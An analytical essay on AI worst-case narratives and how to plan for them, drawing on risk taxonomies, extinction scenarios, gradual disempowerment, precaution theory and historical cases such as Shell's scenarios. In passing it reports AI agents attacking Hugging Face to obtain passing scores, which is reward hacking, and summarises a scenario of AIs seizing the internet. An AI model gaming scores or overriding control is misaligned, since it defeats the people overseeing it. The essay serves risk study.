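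If the same thing happens in pretraining, the most famous hostile machines may not be the ones that influence models most. The T-800 has little in common with a chatbot. HAL 9000 is a much closer match because it is polite, helpful and good at its job until the crew discuss shutting it down. A loyal human secretary who turns on an employer would also be a closer match. This is a guess, because the experiments used small, concentrated sets of stories at the end of training, and a single film is a tiny part of the pretraining data.

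Stories are only one of several influences on how AI systems behave. In July 2026 Xiaoqing Sun, Arthur Conmy and Josh Engels published *Where Do LLM Values Come From?*, a study of the openly available model Olmo 3. They found that the model's values changed during post-training in ways its developers may not have intended, and that it became less safe after one stage. It was unclear how the training data caused these changes. The agents that attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score also suggest an influence other than fiction. They behaved more like systems trained to earn scores than like systems that had learned from stories about Skynet, though the investigators did not examine their training.

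## Which risks and outcomes do the familiar stories leave out?

Most of the risks that researchers list for AI play little or no part in the stories of the Terminator, the Borg and economic collapse. Readers can check this against the AI Risk Repository, a database led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). To build it, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024) searched for documents that classify AI risks and copied out the risks in them. The March 2026 edition contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. The team sorted these risks into seven domains and 24 subdomains and calculated what share of the documents mentions each.

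The table gives those shares and shows which subdomains the three stories cover. A risk counts as central if the plot is about it, and as background if it only advances the plot, either on screen or in *Bad Robot*. Some of these placements are debatable.

| Domain | Central to a story | In the background | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity (70%) | None | None | Unfair discrimination (63%); toxic content (33%); AI that works worse for some groups (16%) |
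| Privacy and security (67%) | Loss of privacy (56%): Borg | Attacks on AI systems (34%): Borg | None |
| Misinformation (47%) | None | None | False information (37%); loss of a shared reality (16%) |
| Malicious actors and misuse (73%) | None | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm (60%): Terminator; disinformation and surveillance (51%): economic collapse | Fraud and manipulation (37%) |
| Human-computer interaction (52%) | Loss of human agency (34%): Borg | Overreliance (33%): Terminator | None |
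| Socioeconomic and environmental harm (77%) | Inequality and worse jobs (44%), devaluation of human effort (32%): economic collapse | Concentration of power (41%): Borg, economic collapse; failures of governance (27%): economic collapse; competitive races (21%): Terminator | Environmental harm (38%) |
| AI safety, failures and limitations (78%) | AI with conflicting goals (49%), dangerous capabilities (26%): Terminator | None | Unreliable AI (56%); AI that nobody can explain (30%); risks from many AIs interacting (7%); the welfare of AI itself (3%) |

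Only six of the 24 subdomains are central to any of the three stories, and eleven are absent from all of them. Five subdomains appear in more than half of the documents, but only one of these, loss of privacy, is central to a story. Unfair discrimination, the most common subdomain, is absent. Unreliable AI, such as a medical system that overlooks a tumour, is also absent, because all three stories depend on AI that works extremely well.

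The percentages show which risks the writers of such lists think of, and the database does not record how likely or severe any risk is. Those writers also miss risks, with the average document covering only eight of the 24 subdomains. Just five documents mention risks from many AIs interacting. A few months after this edition appeared, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face together.

### Five routes to extinction

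Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, made a shorter inventory, limited to ways in which AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort these by whether anybody intended to kill and, if so, who. Each of the five categories has a story to illustrate it:

- Nobody. Robots gain legal rights and do almost all the work. Farmland becomes more profitable under solar panels than under crops, and people, who by now have little money and few votes, starve.
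- A state. Governments give their drone fleets fixed rules for retaliation. One violation sets off a series of automatic counterattacks, which grows into a global war.
- An institution. Robotics companies with their own mines, factories and defences end up fighting governments. One company releases deadly pathogens and keeps the vaccine for its employees.
- A few individuals. Terrorists who want humanity to die out rehearse their attack in detailed simulations until it works.
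- An AI. A social media system obtains a copy of a much more capable AI, and together they take over the internet. Many people side with them in the war that follows. Once robots can run the economy alone, the AIs use the surviving humans as raw material.

The categories cover all forms of killing, but Critch and Tsimerman leave out extinction through falling birth rates. They also count a death as intentional if it results from an attempt to kill someone else, so the war between states counts as intentional killing even though no government wanted humanity to end.

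Only the last story closely resembles *The Terminator*. The first begins like an economic collapse, except that the economy keeps growing while people drop out of it. In the other three, people decide to kill and AI makes them better at it. None of the five matches the Borg, whose victims survive. This doesn't make any of the routes likely, and each story has so many steps that it will almost certainly not happen as written. The categories are more useful than the stories because they show how many plans to prevent extinction deal with only one culprit.

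### Misuse and the concentration of power

*The Terminator* is about a machine that disobeys, so it leaves out misuse, in which a person uses an obedient machine to do harm. Research that makes AI follow its user's intentions more reliably would not stop a user who intends to write malware or defraud pensioners. Developers have to train the system to refuse such requests or restrict who can use it. AI helps criminals much as it helps businesses, by reducing the number of people they need to hire or persuade.

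AI could also concentrate power. Rulers have traditionally needed soldiers, officials and workers, who can refuse orders, go on strike or leak secrets. If AI could do their jobs, a small group might keep power without their cooperation. This would not require the AI to rebel or anyone to have an implant. In *Bad Robot*, a few owners end up in control only after an economic collapse or the creation of a hive mind, but in reality power could become concentrated while the economy was doing well.

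Competition currently makes a takeover by one company harder. AI Futures Project estimated that the leading company was no more than two months ahead of its closest rivals in 2025. But a government that controlled several companies would not face the same competition, and a two-month lead could matter more if AI began to improve itself quickly.

Power can also shift between countries. In *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, Gwagwa and Mollema (2024) describe a "more realistic, less dystopian" worst case in which rich countries and their companies decide how everyone may use AI. Poorer countries cannot afford to build competing models, so they have to accept foreign products and the values built into them. Gwagwa and Mollema also argue that culture affects what people regard as a worst case, which may help explain why a list of archetypes from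 American film and television does not include this one.

Measures against misuse can make the concentration of power worse. Critch and Tsimerman point out that any way of preventing the killing of humanity requires somebody with the power to do so. Somebody would have to control MIRI's proposed global off switch, for example. A story with a single villain hides this difficulty, because the audience assumes that whoever defeats the villain can be trusted.

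### When AI pursues what people can measure

Paul Christiano described a slower kind of failure in a 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*. It develops roughly like this:

1. People train AI systems on results they can measure. A city that wants less crime, for instance, might reward a system for reducing the number of reported crimes.
2. The measure and the real aim come apart. Reports also fall if victims find it harder to contact the police.
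3. At first, people notice such problems and improve the measure.
4. As AI systems become more capable and run more of society, people can no longer check the results themselves. They rely on other AI systems to do it, which they have also trained on things they can measure.
5. The official figures look good, but people gradually lose the ability to steer society towards what they want.

This story doesn't require a machine that hates anyone or seizes power on a particular day. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were an earlier and far more dramatic example of the same problem, because they pursued a passing score rather than what the score was meant to measure.

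The same mistake can cause discrimination today. A 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues, which the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh cites as an example of biased AI, examined an algorithm that helped American health providers decide which patients needed extra care. It predicted patients' future medical costs and used these as a measure of how ill they were. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm underestimated how much care Black patients needed.

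Obermeyer's team discovered the problem because they also had medical records showing how ill the patients were. Encouragingly, people outside the company found the error and worked with the developer to reduce it. Christiano's fourth step covers cases where no such independent record exists or nobody can understand it.

### Disasters without a decisive moment

Discussions of existential risk usually assume a single turning point. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the decisive view and contrasts it with accumulative risk, in which many smaller harms build up, even without superintelligence. Misinformation, cyberattacks, surveillance and lost jobs each weaken a society's ability to cope. Eventually, an event it would once have survived makes several of its systems fail together, and the society never recovers.

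If Kasirzadeh's accumulative view is right, present harms and existential risk are connected. Geoffrey Hinton told CNN in 2023 that the concerns of Timnit Gebru, the founder of DAIR, were different from his and not "existentially serious". On the accumulative view, some of the harms she studies could contribute to the catastrophe he fears. This applies only to harms that damage something a society depends on. A biased hiring program is wrong even though it probably doesn't do that kind of damage.

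*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) notes that the two groups support many of the same policies, and that one of their main disagreements is over how likely uncontrollable AI is. Kasirzadeh's argument does not settle that question, but it gives both groups a reason to care about some of the same problems.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without a breakthrough or a final shock. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people for work, taxes and military service. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, even if nobody sets out to neglect them. Culture may change too, as AI produces more of what people read and watch. The effects reinforce each other, because people who earn less also have less influence over the rules.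 Unlike a dictatorship, this could leave nobody in charge, since owners who made decisions themselves might lose business to those who let AI decide.

Someone who expected an economic collapse would look for the wrong warning signs. Unemployment and bad loans might warn of the collapse in Citrini's story, but gradual disempowerment could come with high growth and a rising stock market. In Critch and Tsimerman's story of unintended extinction, share prices stop following human prosperity because robots make and buy most of the goods. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that better-designed AI models would not be enough to protect against such a slide, and that much of the protection would have to come from managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's needs are met.

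### Would people notice in time?

*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues from a sociological perspective that accounts of gradual AI catastrophe ignore the time a slow disaster gives people to respond. Jedlička finds that the accounts by Kasirzadeh and by Kulveit's team describe many ways one harm can worsen another, but none in which protests, new laws or a change of opinion slow the damage. In these accounts, society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition", which is hard to reconcile with how people have treated earlier technologies.

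Constant harm from AI does not always add up to a catastrophe, because institutions can repair some of the damage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a society collapses when the damage to it reaches 100 points, AI adds 5 points a year, and institutions repair a fixed share of the existing damage each year. If they repair 10 percent, the damage levels off at 50 points, where yearly repairs equal the 5 points AI adds. If they repair only 4 percent, the society collapses after about 40 years. Even holding the damage steady may not be enough. A sudden shock of 50 points would destroy a society already at 50, though the same society could have survived that shock when undamaged.

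The gradual accounts are therefore most convincing about harms that also weaken people's ability to repair the damage. Misinformation can do this by making it harder for voters to agree that there is a problem, and so can a loss of economic power. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, people do protest when their food runs out, but by then robots outnumber them and do all the important work. Protests a few years earlier might have succeeded, but many people were then starting to think of their robots as friends.

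People can also notice a problem and fail to fix it, as OpenAI did a few days before its agents attacked Hugging Face. But a company with a deadline is a poor model for a whole society, which has courts, journalists and elections.

Jedlička's objection makes a smooth, unopposed decline look unlikely, but Jedlička still expects serious conflict over AI, perhaps before the technology has done most of the harm that people fear. Jedlička calls such a break in social life a "social singularity". Kulveit and colleagues think people can avoid decline with international coordination, regulation and much more research.

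### The stories that experts miss

For *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022), Chubb, Reed and Cowling interviewed 25 scholars online in the summer of 2020 and asked which stories about AI were common and which were missing. The scholars worked in fields from computing to literature, and 16 of them did not identify as male.

The participants thought the common stories were too extreme, with AI either solving every problem, sometimes as if by magic, or threatening people's jobs or humanity's existence. They mentioned *The Terminator* most often, followed by HAL from *2001*. Several complained that such films leave out the designers and programmers, so the machine seems responsible for everything.

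When asked what was missing, more than half of the participants spoke about art and creativity. Others wanted stories about science, education, health, the environment, relationships or social justice. One participant pointed to farms, supply chains and postal sorting, where AI makes small improvements that hardly anyone sees. Another admitted that many of these stories "are going to be boring". One social scientist, however, warned that the police already stop and search some communities too often and that AI might make this worse.

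Chubb and colleagues recorded what these scholars believed about AI stories, but did not count the stories themselves. Their questions assumed that some stories were dominant and others were missing, which encouraged participants to talk about a gap. Some of the participants' judgements now look less plausible. One scientist dismissed the idea that AI could substitute for humans as "absolute nonsense", but by May 2026 Ken Griffin was describing AI agents that did the work of people with doctorates in finance. The scholars' list of missing stories is better evidence of what they wanted AI to do than of what it will do.

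Their complaint resembles the distinction between "strong" and "weak" AI narratives that Tucker's *WHO and artificial intelligence* (2025) takes from Bory and colleagues. Strong narratives, which include all three archetypes, are about AI that resembles or surpasses humans, or that transforms the whole world. Weak narratives are about a particular use in a particular place, such as software that looks for tuberculosis on chest X-rays. "Weak" refers to the narrow scope of the technology, not the importance of the story.

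Weak narratives are easy to find outside films and headlines. Tucker examined eight World Health Organization (WHO) reports on the future of health from 2021 to 2024. Strong narratives were rare and appeared only in introductions, where they made the subject seem urgent. Otherwise, the reports dealt with matters such as poor data, bias and hospitals that lack the necessary equipment. Tucker does not regard this focus as neutral, because the WHO chose the experts and the method, and the results supported policies it already had.

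Replacing every strong narrative with a weak one would also leave something out. Someone who studied AI one application at a time could approve of each and never consider their combined effect. Gradual disempowerment is a strong narrative made up of weak ones, because every step could be an ordinary and useful product.

### Outcomes other than disaster

Progress in AI might also slow down or stop, an outcome that neither *Bad Robot* nor the films include. Skynet would then remain fiction, but the economy could still suffer. Citrini's crisis depends on AI's success, but if AI did much less than investors hope, companies that had borrowed to build data centres might be unable to repay their loans.

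Many outcomes will probably be good for some people and bad for others, so they don't fit a story in which AI as a whole is a blessing or a curse. One scholar in Chubb's study, who can't see well enough to drive, was looking forward to self-driving cars, but the scholar's partner hated the idea. Another pointed out that the same technology can detect movement in military drone video and help doctors read hospital scans.

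Critch and Tsimerman gave little space to the benefits of AI because they expected AI companies' advertisements to cover them thoroughly. This is reasonable in a paper about extinction, but a reader deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what people would lose by waiting. The benefits also help explain the danger, because people would not hand over important decisions to AI unless it was useful to them.

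In worst-case stories, governments and the public also tend to do nothing, or to act only when it is too late, as in Citrini's essay and *Bad Robot*. Jedlička expects a much less orderly future, in which countries adopt AI at different speeds, movements for and against it provoke each other, and public opinion changes suddenly.

People may even react to a disaster that has not happened. Jedlička gives the example of a healthy bank that fails because its customers believe it will and rush to withdraw their money. Citrini's essay may have had a small effect of this kind on the companies it named. If a warning instead persuades people to act in time, the disaster never comes and the warning looks like a false alarm.

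## When is it right to plan for the worst case?

A precaution can be worth its cost even if the disaster it guards against would probably never have happened. Most people who insure their homes against fire never have one, and few of them think they wasted the money. The usual way to judge such decisions is by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. A precaution pays if:

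reduction in probability × loss > cost of the precaution

Suppose governments could spend $1 billion on a system for shutting down data centres quickly in an emergency, and an AI catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The system would be worth its cost if it lowered the probability of the catastrophe by more than 1 in 10,000. The table shows three possibilities, all with invented numbers.

| Chance of catastrophe without the system | Chance with it | Average loss avoided | Worth $1 billion? |
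|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | Nothing | No |
| 1% | 0.995% | $0.5 billion | No |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | $5 billion | Yes |

Only the least likely catastrophe justifies the spending, because the system does the most to prevent it. People who argue about whether an AI catastrophe has a 1 percent or a 30 percent chance often leave out how far a particular measure would reduce that chance, which matters just as much.

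### Why a small chance is enough to investigate

Research usually costs much less than the precaution it might lead to, so it is easier to justify. Suppose nobody has designed the shutdown system yet, and a $10 million study has a 1 in 100 chance of finding a design that works as well as the one in the last row. Success would be worth $4 billion after subtracting the cost of building the system, so the study is worth $40 million on average, four times its price.

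The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was responding to the 2023 *Nature* editorial against talk of AI doomsday, in which the editors contrasted "fearmongering narratives" about existential risk with serious discussion of actual risks.

Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The day before, engineers at Thiokol, which supplied parts for its booster rockets, had warned that cold weather could make the rockets' seals fail. Thiokol's managers first recommended a delay, then overruled the engineers under pressure from NASA. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, but the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed put the risk at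 about 1 in 100.

The engineers had no large statistical trials to support their warning, and Price uses this to answer people who call AI risk speculative. The probabilities in risk management come from expert judgement and are often imprecise and disputed. A decision to do nothing relies on the same kind of judgement.

Price also thinks that anyone who wants to dismiss the danger of AI needs much stronger evidence than someone who wants to study it. Criminal courts set a high burden of proof, which lets some guilty people go free, because convicting an innocent person is worse. With AI, wrongly dismissing the danger could kill eight billion people, while wrongly investigating it would waste time and money. Price thinks the editors of *Nature* could not have had strong enough evidence to dismiss the danger when leading AI researchers such as Stuart Russell disagreed with them.

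This is a convincing case for investigating, but it helps less in deciding how much risk to accept. Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident per 10 million flights, as a very crude upper limit on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. Airlines can measure their rate because they make about 100,000 flights a day. Nobody could show that either an advanced AI system or a worldwide ban on AI meets the same standard.

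### When the imagined loss is enormous

The expected-loss formula has a well-known weakness, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Suppose a stranger demands your wallet and threatens to kill a trillion people by magic if you refuse. If there is a one in a billion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected loss from refusing is a thousand lives, so under the formula, you should seemingly hand over the wallet. Somebody could defend any AI policy in the same way by imagining a large enough disaster.

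Price replies that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are far from tiny. That is true of many estimates, but the strength of the reply depends on how reliable they are, and forecasters disagree widely.

A better answer is that the formula requires a precaution to make the harm less likely. Nothing suggests that paying the stranger would do that, since he might just as well kill people because you paid. To tell whether a precaution reduces the risk or increases it, people need a plausible mechanism for the harm, so that they can see which step the precaution would interrupt. RAND's study of extinction described part of such a mechanism for AI by listing the abilities a system would need to kill everyone. The shutdown system in the example would interfere with one of them, the ability to keep running.

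To pass this test, a mechanism has to give people a reason to think that the precaution would help, but it doesn't have to be likely.

### Precautions have worst cases too

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein attacked the strong form of the precautionary principle, which demands regulation of an activity even if nobody can show it is likely to do significant harm. He argued that every option, including inaction, creates some risk, so the principle forbids them all and is "literally paralyzing". A halt to AI development, for instance, might delay new medicines, give the lead to a government that ignored the halt, or require an enforcer with dangerous power over everyone else.

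Some precautions against imagined catastrophes have done great harm. Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, point out that mistaken forecasts of catastrophic overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s contributed to forced sterilisation in several countries and to China's one-child policy. In 2021 Sri Lanka's government, worried about pollution, suddenly banned synthetic fertilisers and pesticides, which contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis.

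The problem is harder when nobody can estimate the probabilities, which may be true of AI. One rule for such cases, maximin, is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, takes an example from the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. With option A you either get $100 or get shot, and with option B you either get $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, B is clearly the sensible choice.

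Gardiner, building on John Rawls, thinks the rule fits when the probabilities are unknown, the worst outcome is unacceptable and the chooser cares little about the gains they give up. He adds that the threat must be realistic, which would rule out the stranger with magic powers.

Sunstein objects that people usually care a great deal about what they give up. Losing the chance of an extra $50 is trivial, but eliminating the worst cases of AI would also eliminate enormous gains in health, safety and income. In another example, a new technology might bring net benefits of $2 billion a year or a net loss of $10 million. Maximin would ban it, which seems absurd. The rule can also use up a budget. A country that spent heavily on preventing each of 20 possible catastrophes might have nothing left to prevent a serious harm that is 90 percent likely. Supporters of the rule once applied it to nuclear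 power and genetically modified crops, and Sunstein thinks both examples now look badly out of date.

He recommends asking how much worse the worst outcome is than the others, and what people would lose by avoiding it. They can often give rough answers to both questions without any probabilities. Testing an AI model's hacking ability before release might delay a product by a few weeks, so even a poorly understood danger could justify the test. People would lose far more from a worldwide halt, which also has frightening worst cases of its own, so it needs a much stronger argument.

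Sunstein concludes that strong measures are reasonable against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability when it would be imprudent to wait and learn more, and that if people end up taking too many precautions, "so be it". In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2006), he gave a reason to worry about taking too few, since politicians tend to delay when the costs are immediate and the benefits are in the distant future.

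### Reasonable worst cases

People who spend a lot of time preparing for an extreme event may start to treat it as the likely one. The British government tries to prevent this in its National Risk Register, a public list of the most serious dangers facing the country. For each danger, officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of a risk, after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Panels of outside experts review the scenarios, and officials then rate each one in two ways:

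- Likelihood, in five bands from less than 0.2 percent to more than 25 percent. The period is usually five years, but two for attacks and other deliberate harm, because those threats change faster.
- Impact, from 1 (minor) to 5 (catastrophic), based on harm to people, essential services, the economy and several other things.

The scenario for a pandemic, for instance, assumes that half the population falls ill. Officials rate its impact as catastrophic and its likelihood as 5 to 25 percent. Readers are less likely to mistake the scenario for a forecast because the probability appears beside it. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment*, which uses a similar method, says that such scenarios do not predict what is most likely to happen.

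A detailed worst case can still prepare people for the wrong disaster. Before COVID-19, British planners assumed that a plan for pandemic influenza would largely work for other respiratory diseases. According to the Cabinet Office, the government has since broadened its scenario to reflect more possible pandemics. The government also uses national stockpiles and teams of experts to prepare for consequences that many emergencies share, such as the loss of essential services.

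Precautions that help in many situations are easier to justify because their value depends less on the probability of the worst one. If the $1 billion shutdown system also prevented $900 million of losses from ordinary malfunctions, the reduction in the risk of catastrophe would have to be worth only the remaining $100 million. Lowering that risk by 1 in 100,000 would then be enough, a tenth of the reduction originally required.

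The register is less suitable for the risk of extinction. Its lowest likelihood band includes both a 1 in 1,000 chance and a 1 in 10 million chance, and its highest impact rating applies to both a terrible pandemic and the end of humanity. Price's principle depends on these differences. Excluding highly unlikely extremes makes sense for someone deciding how many hospital beds to prepare, but it could rule out the events that Price most wants people to examine.

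AI also fits awkwardly into the categories of the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026). The government treats AI as a chronic risk, one that does its damage gradually over many years, and assesses it separately from sudden emergencies. In February 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis said in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that loss-of-control scenarios were in a different document, the science department's AI risk register. The national register came out on 14 July, the day after the attack on Hugging Face ended. That attack lasted only a few days, so at least some failures of control can be sudden.

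Bank regulators use worst cases in a similar way. Since the 2008 financial crisis, the US Federal Reserve has tested whether large banks could survive an imaginary recession. In its 2024 test, unemployment rose to 10 percent and house prices fell by 36 percent. The Federal Reserve estimated each bank's losses and checked whether the bank would still have enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses. Banks that do worse generally have to hold more capital, which protects them in milder recessions too.

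Unemployment rises only slightly higher in the Citrini essay than in the 2024 test, so American banks have, in a sense, already been tested on part of that story. But much of the early damage in the essay falls on investment funds and life insurers, which do not take the test.

### Asteroids

*Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about objects on course to hit the Earth, came out in 1998. skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who says the films drew wide attention and coincided with political support for work on asteroids. Ord considers the outcome a real success. Also in 1998, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90 percent of the near-Earth asteroids wider than a kilometre within a decade.

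At most, the films seem to have helped a plan that already existed. A NASA workshop had proposed a similar survey in 1992, after a request from Congress. Ord also mentions that astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter in 1994.

The case does show that a silly film need not lead to bad policy. In *Armageddon*, oil drillers land on an asteroid to blow it up, but the real programme needed telescopes. Craters had already shown that large objects hit planets, and astronomers could estimate how often. The survey was cheap, produced useful science and was hard to misuse.

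Few AI policies have all these advantages. Nobody had a commercial reason to oppose the asteroid search, whereas a limit on AI would cost some companies a lot of money. Ord was not optimistic about repeating the success with other catastrophic risks.

### The climate scenario RCP8.5

RCP8.5 is a scenario in which countries burn ever more fossil fuel and make no effort to cut greenhouse gas emissions. In this scenario, the world warms by about 4.5°C by 2100, according to The Week's *The worst-case climate scenario just got better*. It was the highest of the standard pathways climate scientists used, yet many people described it as "business as usual". Pielke (2026), in *RCP8.5 is Officially Dead*, quotes two prominent scientists who still defended that description in 2021.

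In 2022 researchers argued about whether climate science paid too much attention to extremes or too little. *Climate Endgame* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) called for much more research on the worst outcomes, including societal collapse and human extinction. It cited studies showing that reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, covered warming of 3°C or more too little for how likely it was. It also gave the precedent of nuclear winter research in 1983, which suggested that smoke from burning cities could chill the planet and helped to build support for disarmament.

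Burgess and colleagues agreed that scientists should study catastrophes but thought extreme scenarios already got plenty of attention. Two of these, RCP8.5 and its successor, SSP5-8.5, accounted for about half of all scenario mentions in the impacts sections of recent IPCC reports. They warned that more attention to extremes would crowd out work on likelier futures.

*Reply to Burgess et al* (Kemp, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that high emissions are not the same thing as a catastrophe, which could come from any of five sources: emissions, the Earth's response to them, the impacts, the fragility of societies, and the way people react. Even if each had only a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one would is about 5 percent. The calculation is correct, but the 1 percent is an assumption. With 0.1 percent instead, the result is about 0.5 percent.

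Both teams could be right, because climate researchers may have relied too heavily on extreme emissions scenarios while neglecting extreme consequences. For example, researchers can use RCP8.5 to estimate crop losses in 2090 without examining whether governments would survive the resulting famine.

In April 2026 an international team published the scenarios for the next round of IPCC reports (Van Vuuren et al., 2026). The team dropped the high-emissions scenario SSP5-8.5 because emissions that high "have become implausible", citing the cost of renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions trends. Donald Trump announced that the United Nations had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!", as Hausfather, Peters and Forster report in *On the death of RCP8.5*.

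Dropping a scenario does not mean a prediction has failed. But people who called RCP8.5 business as usual had presented it as something close to a forecast, which made Trump's attack much easier. The energy analyst Michael Liebreich, whom Revkin quotes in *The Old Worst-Case CO₂ Emissions Track Has Long Been History*, had campaigned against this use of the scenario for years. He thinks RCP8.5 was implausible from the start and that the new paper's explanation is too lenient toward the scenario's defenders. If he is right, we can learn little from its retirement about whether frightening scenarios helped to bring emissions down.

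The dispute does not show that studying extreme warming was a mistake. The new highest scenario leads to about 3.5°C of warming by 2100, but the World Climate Research Programme warns in its *CMIP7 scenarios explainer* that warming could still exceed 4°C, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate will respond. Kemp and colleagues had also pointed out this uncertainty. The scenario team also dropped the most optimistic pathway. Harvey (2026) reports in *The worst-case climate scenario is gone* that van Vuuren thinks the world is in a much worse position than it was 15 years ago.

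People could easily make the same mistake with scenarios about AI, as some journalists already have with the Citrini essay.

### Grey goo

The engineer Eric Drexler came to regret describing a worst case for nanotechnology, the engineering of matter on the scale of atoms and molecules. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), he imagined machines the size of molecules that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If some escaped, they might keep copying themselves until they had consumed every living thing. This became known as the grey goo problem, and it was all many people knew about nanotechnology.

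In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued in a paper that molecular manufacturing would not need machines that copy themselves and roam freely. Fixed factory equipment would be simpler and more efficient, they wrote, so a runaway accident was unlikely. Drexler said he wished he had never used the term "grey goo". The same year, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that anyone would be able to build self-copying machines in the foreseeable future. They were more concerned that the tiny particles in new products might be toxic.

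To be worth planning for, a worst case about a new technology needs both a mechanism and a good reason for someone to build the dangerous version. Grey goo had a mechanism of sorts, since bacteria show that very small things can copy themselves, but nobody had a good reason to build the dangerous version. The fear of losing control of AI does better on this test, because companies have obvious commercial reasons to build AI agents that act on their own.

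The episode is a good example of an investigation that worked. A few experts examined an alarming idea, at little cost, and concluded that the accident was much less likely than it had sounded, although the name "grey goo" remained far better known than their conclusion. The episode is sometimes cited as a false alarm, but no one has built the machines that would test the prediction, and Phoenix and Drexler still thought that somebody might one day make them deliberately as a weapon.

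## How does scenario planning work, and how is it applied to AI?

In scenario planning, people write several contrasting futures and check how a decision would turn out in each. A government that prepares for a single worst case may prepare for the wrong one, as British planners did when they expected influenza and COVID-19 came instead. People using scenario planning don't have to agree on which future is most likely, which makes the method attractive for AI, where forecasters disagree widely.

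Scenario planning grew out of planning for nuclear war. In the 1950s Herman Kahn, a physicist at RAND, began describing possible futures in stories written as if by people living in them. The Citrini essay, a memo dated June 2028, uses the same device. Kahn left RAND in 1961 and founded the Hudson Institute to sell such methods to companies. The oil company Shell was an early client, according to *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022), a history of British energy policy in the 1970s.

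### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

In the 1960s Shell planned with a forecasting system that projected existing trends six years ahead. Pierre Wack, who led the company's scenario work in the 1970s, came to think this was dangerous. In *Scenarios*, Wack (1985) argues that forecasts usually assume tomorrow will resemble today, so they are right often enough for managers to trust them, and then fail when a major change comes. Bradfield, Derbyshire and Wright (2016), in *The critical role of history in scenario thinking*, similarly say that planners use scenarios to understand how the future may differ from the past.

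Wack's first attempt, at Shell's French company, was a grid with two uncertainties. France might have a lot of natural gas or only a little, and its government might open the oil market or go on favouring national companies. The four resulting scenarios didn't help anyone make a decision. They combined uncertainties everybody already knew about and pointed to simplistic, conflicting strategies.

Wack made more progress by looking for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened but whose effects have not yet arrived. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, people know the water will reach the cities downstream a few days later. To find similar elements in the oil market, Wack's team asked what each producing country would want. Saudi Arabia, for instance, could earn far more from oil than it could usefully spend, so it would do better to leave some in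 the ground. Since demand was rising quickly, Wack concluded that a serious disruption was coming whatever else happened.

In September 1972 the team showed Shell's top managers six scenarios. Three had an oil disruption in 1975 and differed in how the world dealt with it. The other three showed what would have to happen for the world to have enough energy anyway. Wack's team called one of these the "three miracles":

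- Oil companies would have to find enormous reserves in every promising region at once.
- Producing countries would have to use up their oil to suit their customers.
- No war, accident or surge in demand could occur, because there would be no spare capacity to deal with it.

Shell's exploration staff gave each region about a 30 percent chance of yielding enough. With only three regions and independent finds, the chance of success in all of them would be under 3 percent. People usually use this kind of arithmetic to argue that dramatic stories are unlikely, but here it made the managers' expectation that nothing would change look unlikely.

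The embargo came in October 1973, and oil prices quadrupled. The magazine strategy+business credits Shell's scenarios with alerting the company's directors to this crisis, to the price shock of 1979 and to the collapse of the oil market in 1986. But even in the highest of the January 1973 scenarios, oil reached only $6.15 a barrel, according to Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. Michael Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist in 1974, had privately guessed $10 to $12, and he writes that the real increase was about what he had expected.

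Jefferson also disputes the date of the team's most famous image, "the Rapids", a stretch of turbulent years that Shell would have to navigate like a canoeist. Wack places it in the 1973 scenarios, while Jefferson dates it to a report of October 1974, a year after the embargo. Both men are recalling work they took part in. *Ghost in a Shell* (Andersson, 2020), a historian's study of the company's archives, describes how one of Wack's disciples continued the "mythologization" of scenarios after leaving Shell.

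According to Turnbull, who used Wack's papers, Wack did warn managers in the 1972 presentation of an imminent "major discontinuity" in the oil market. So the team foresaw the event, but expected it two years later than it happened and predicted far too low an oil price.

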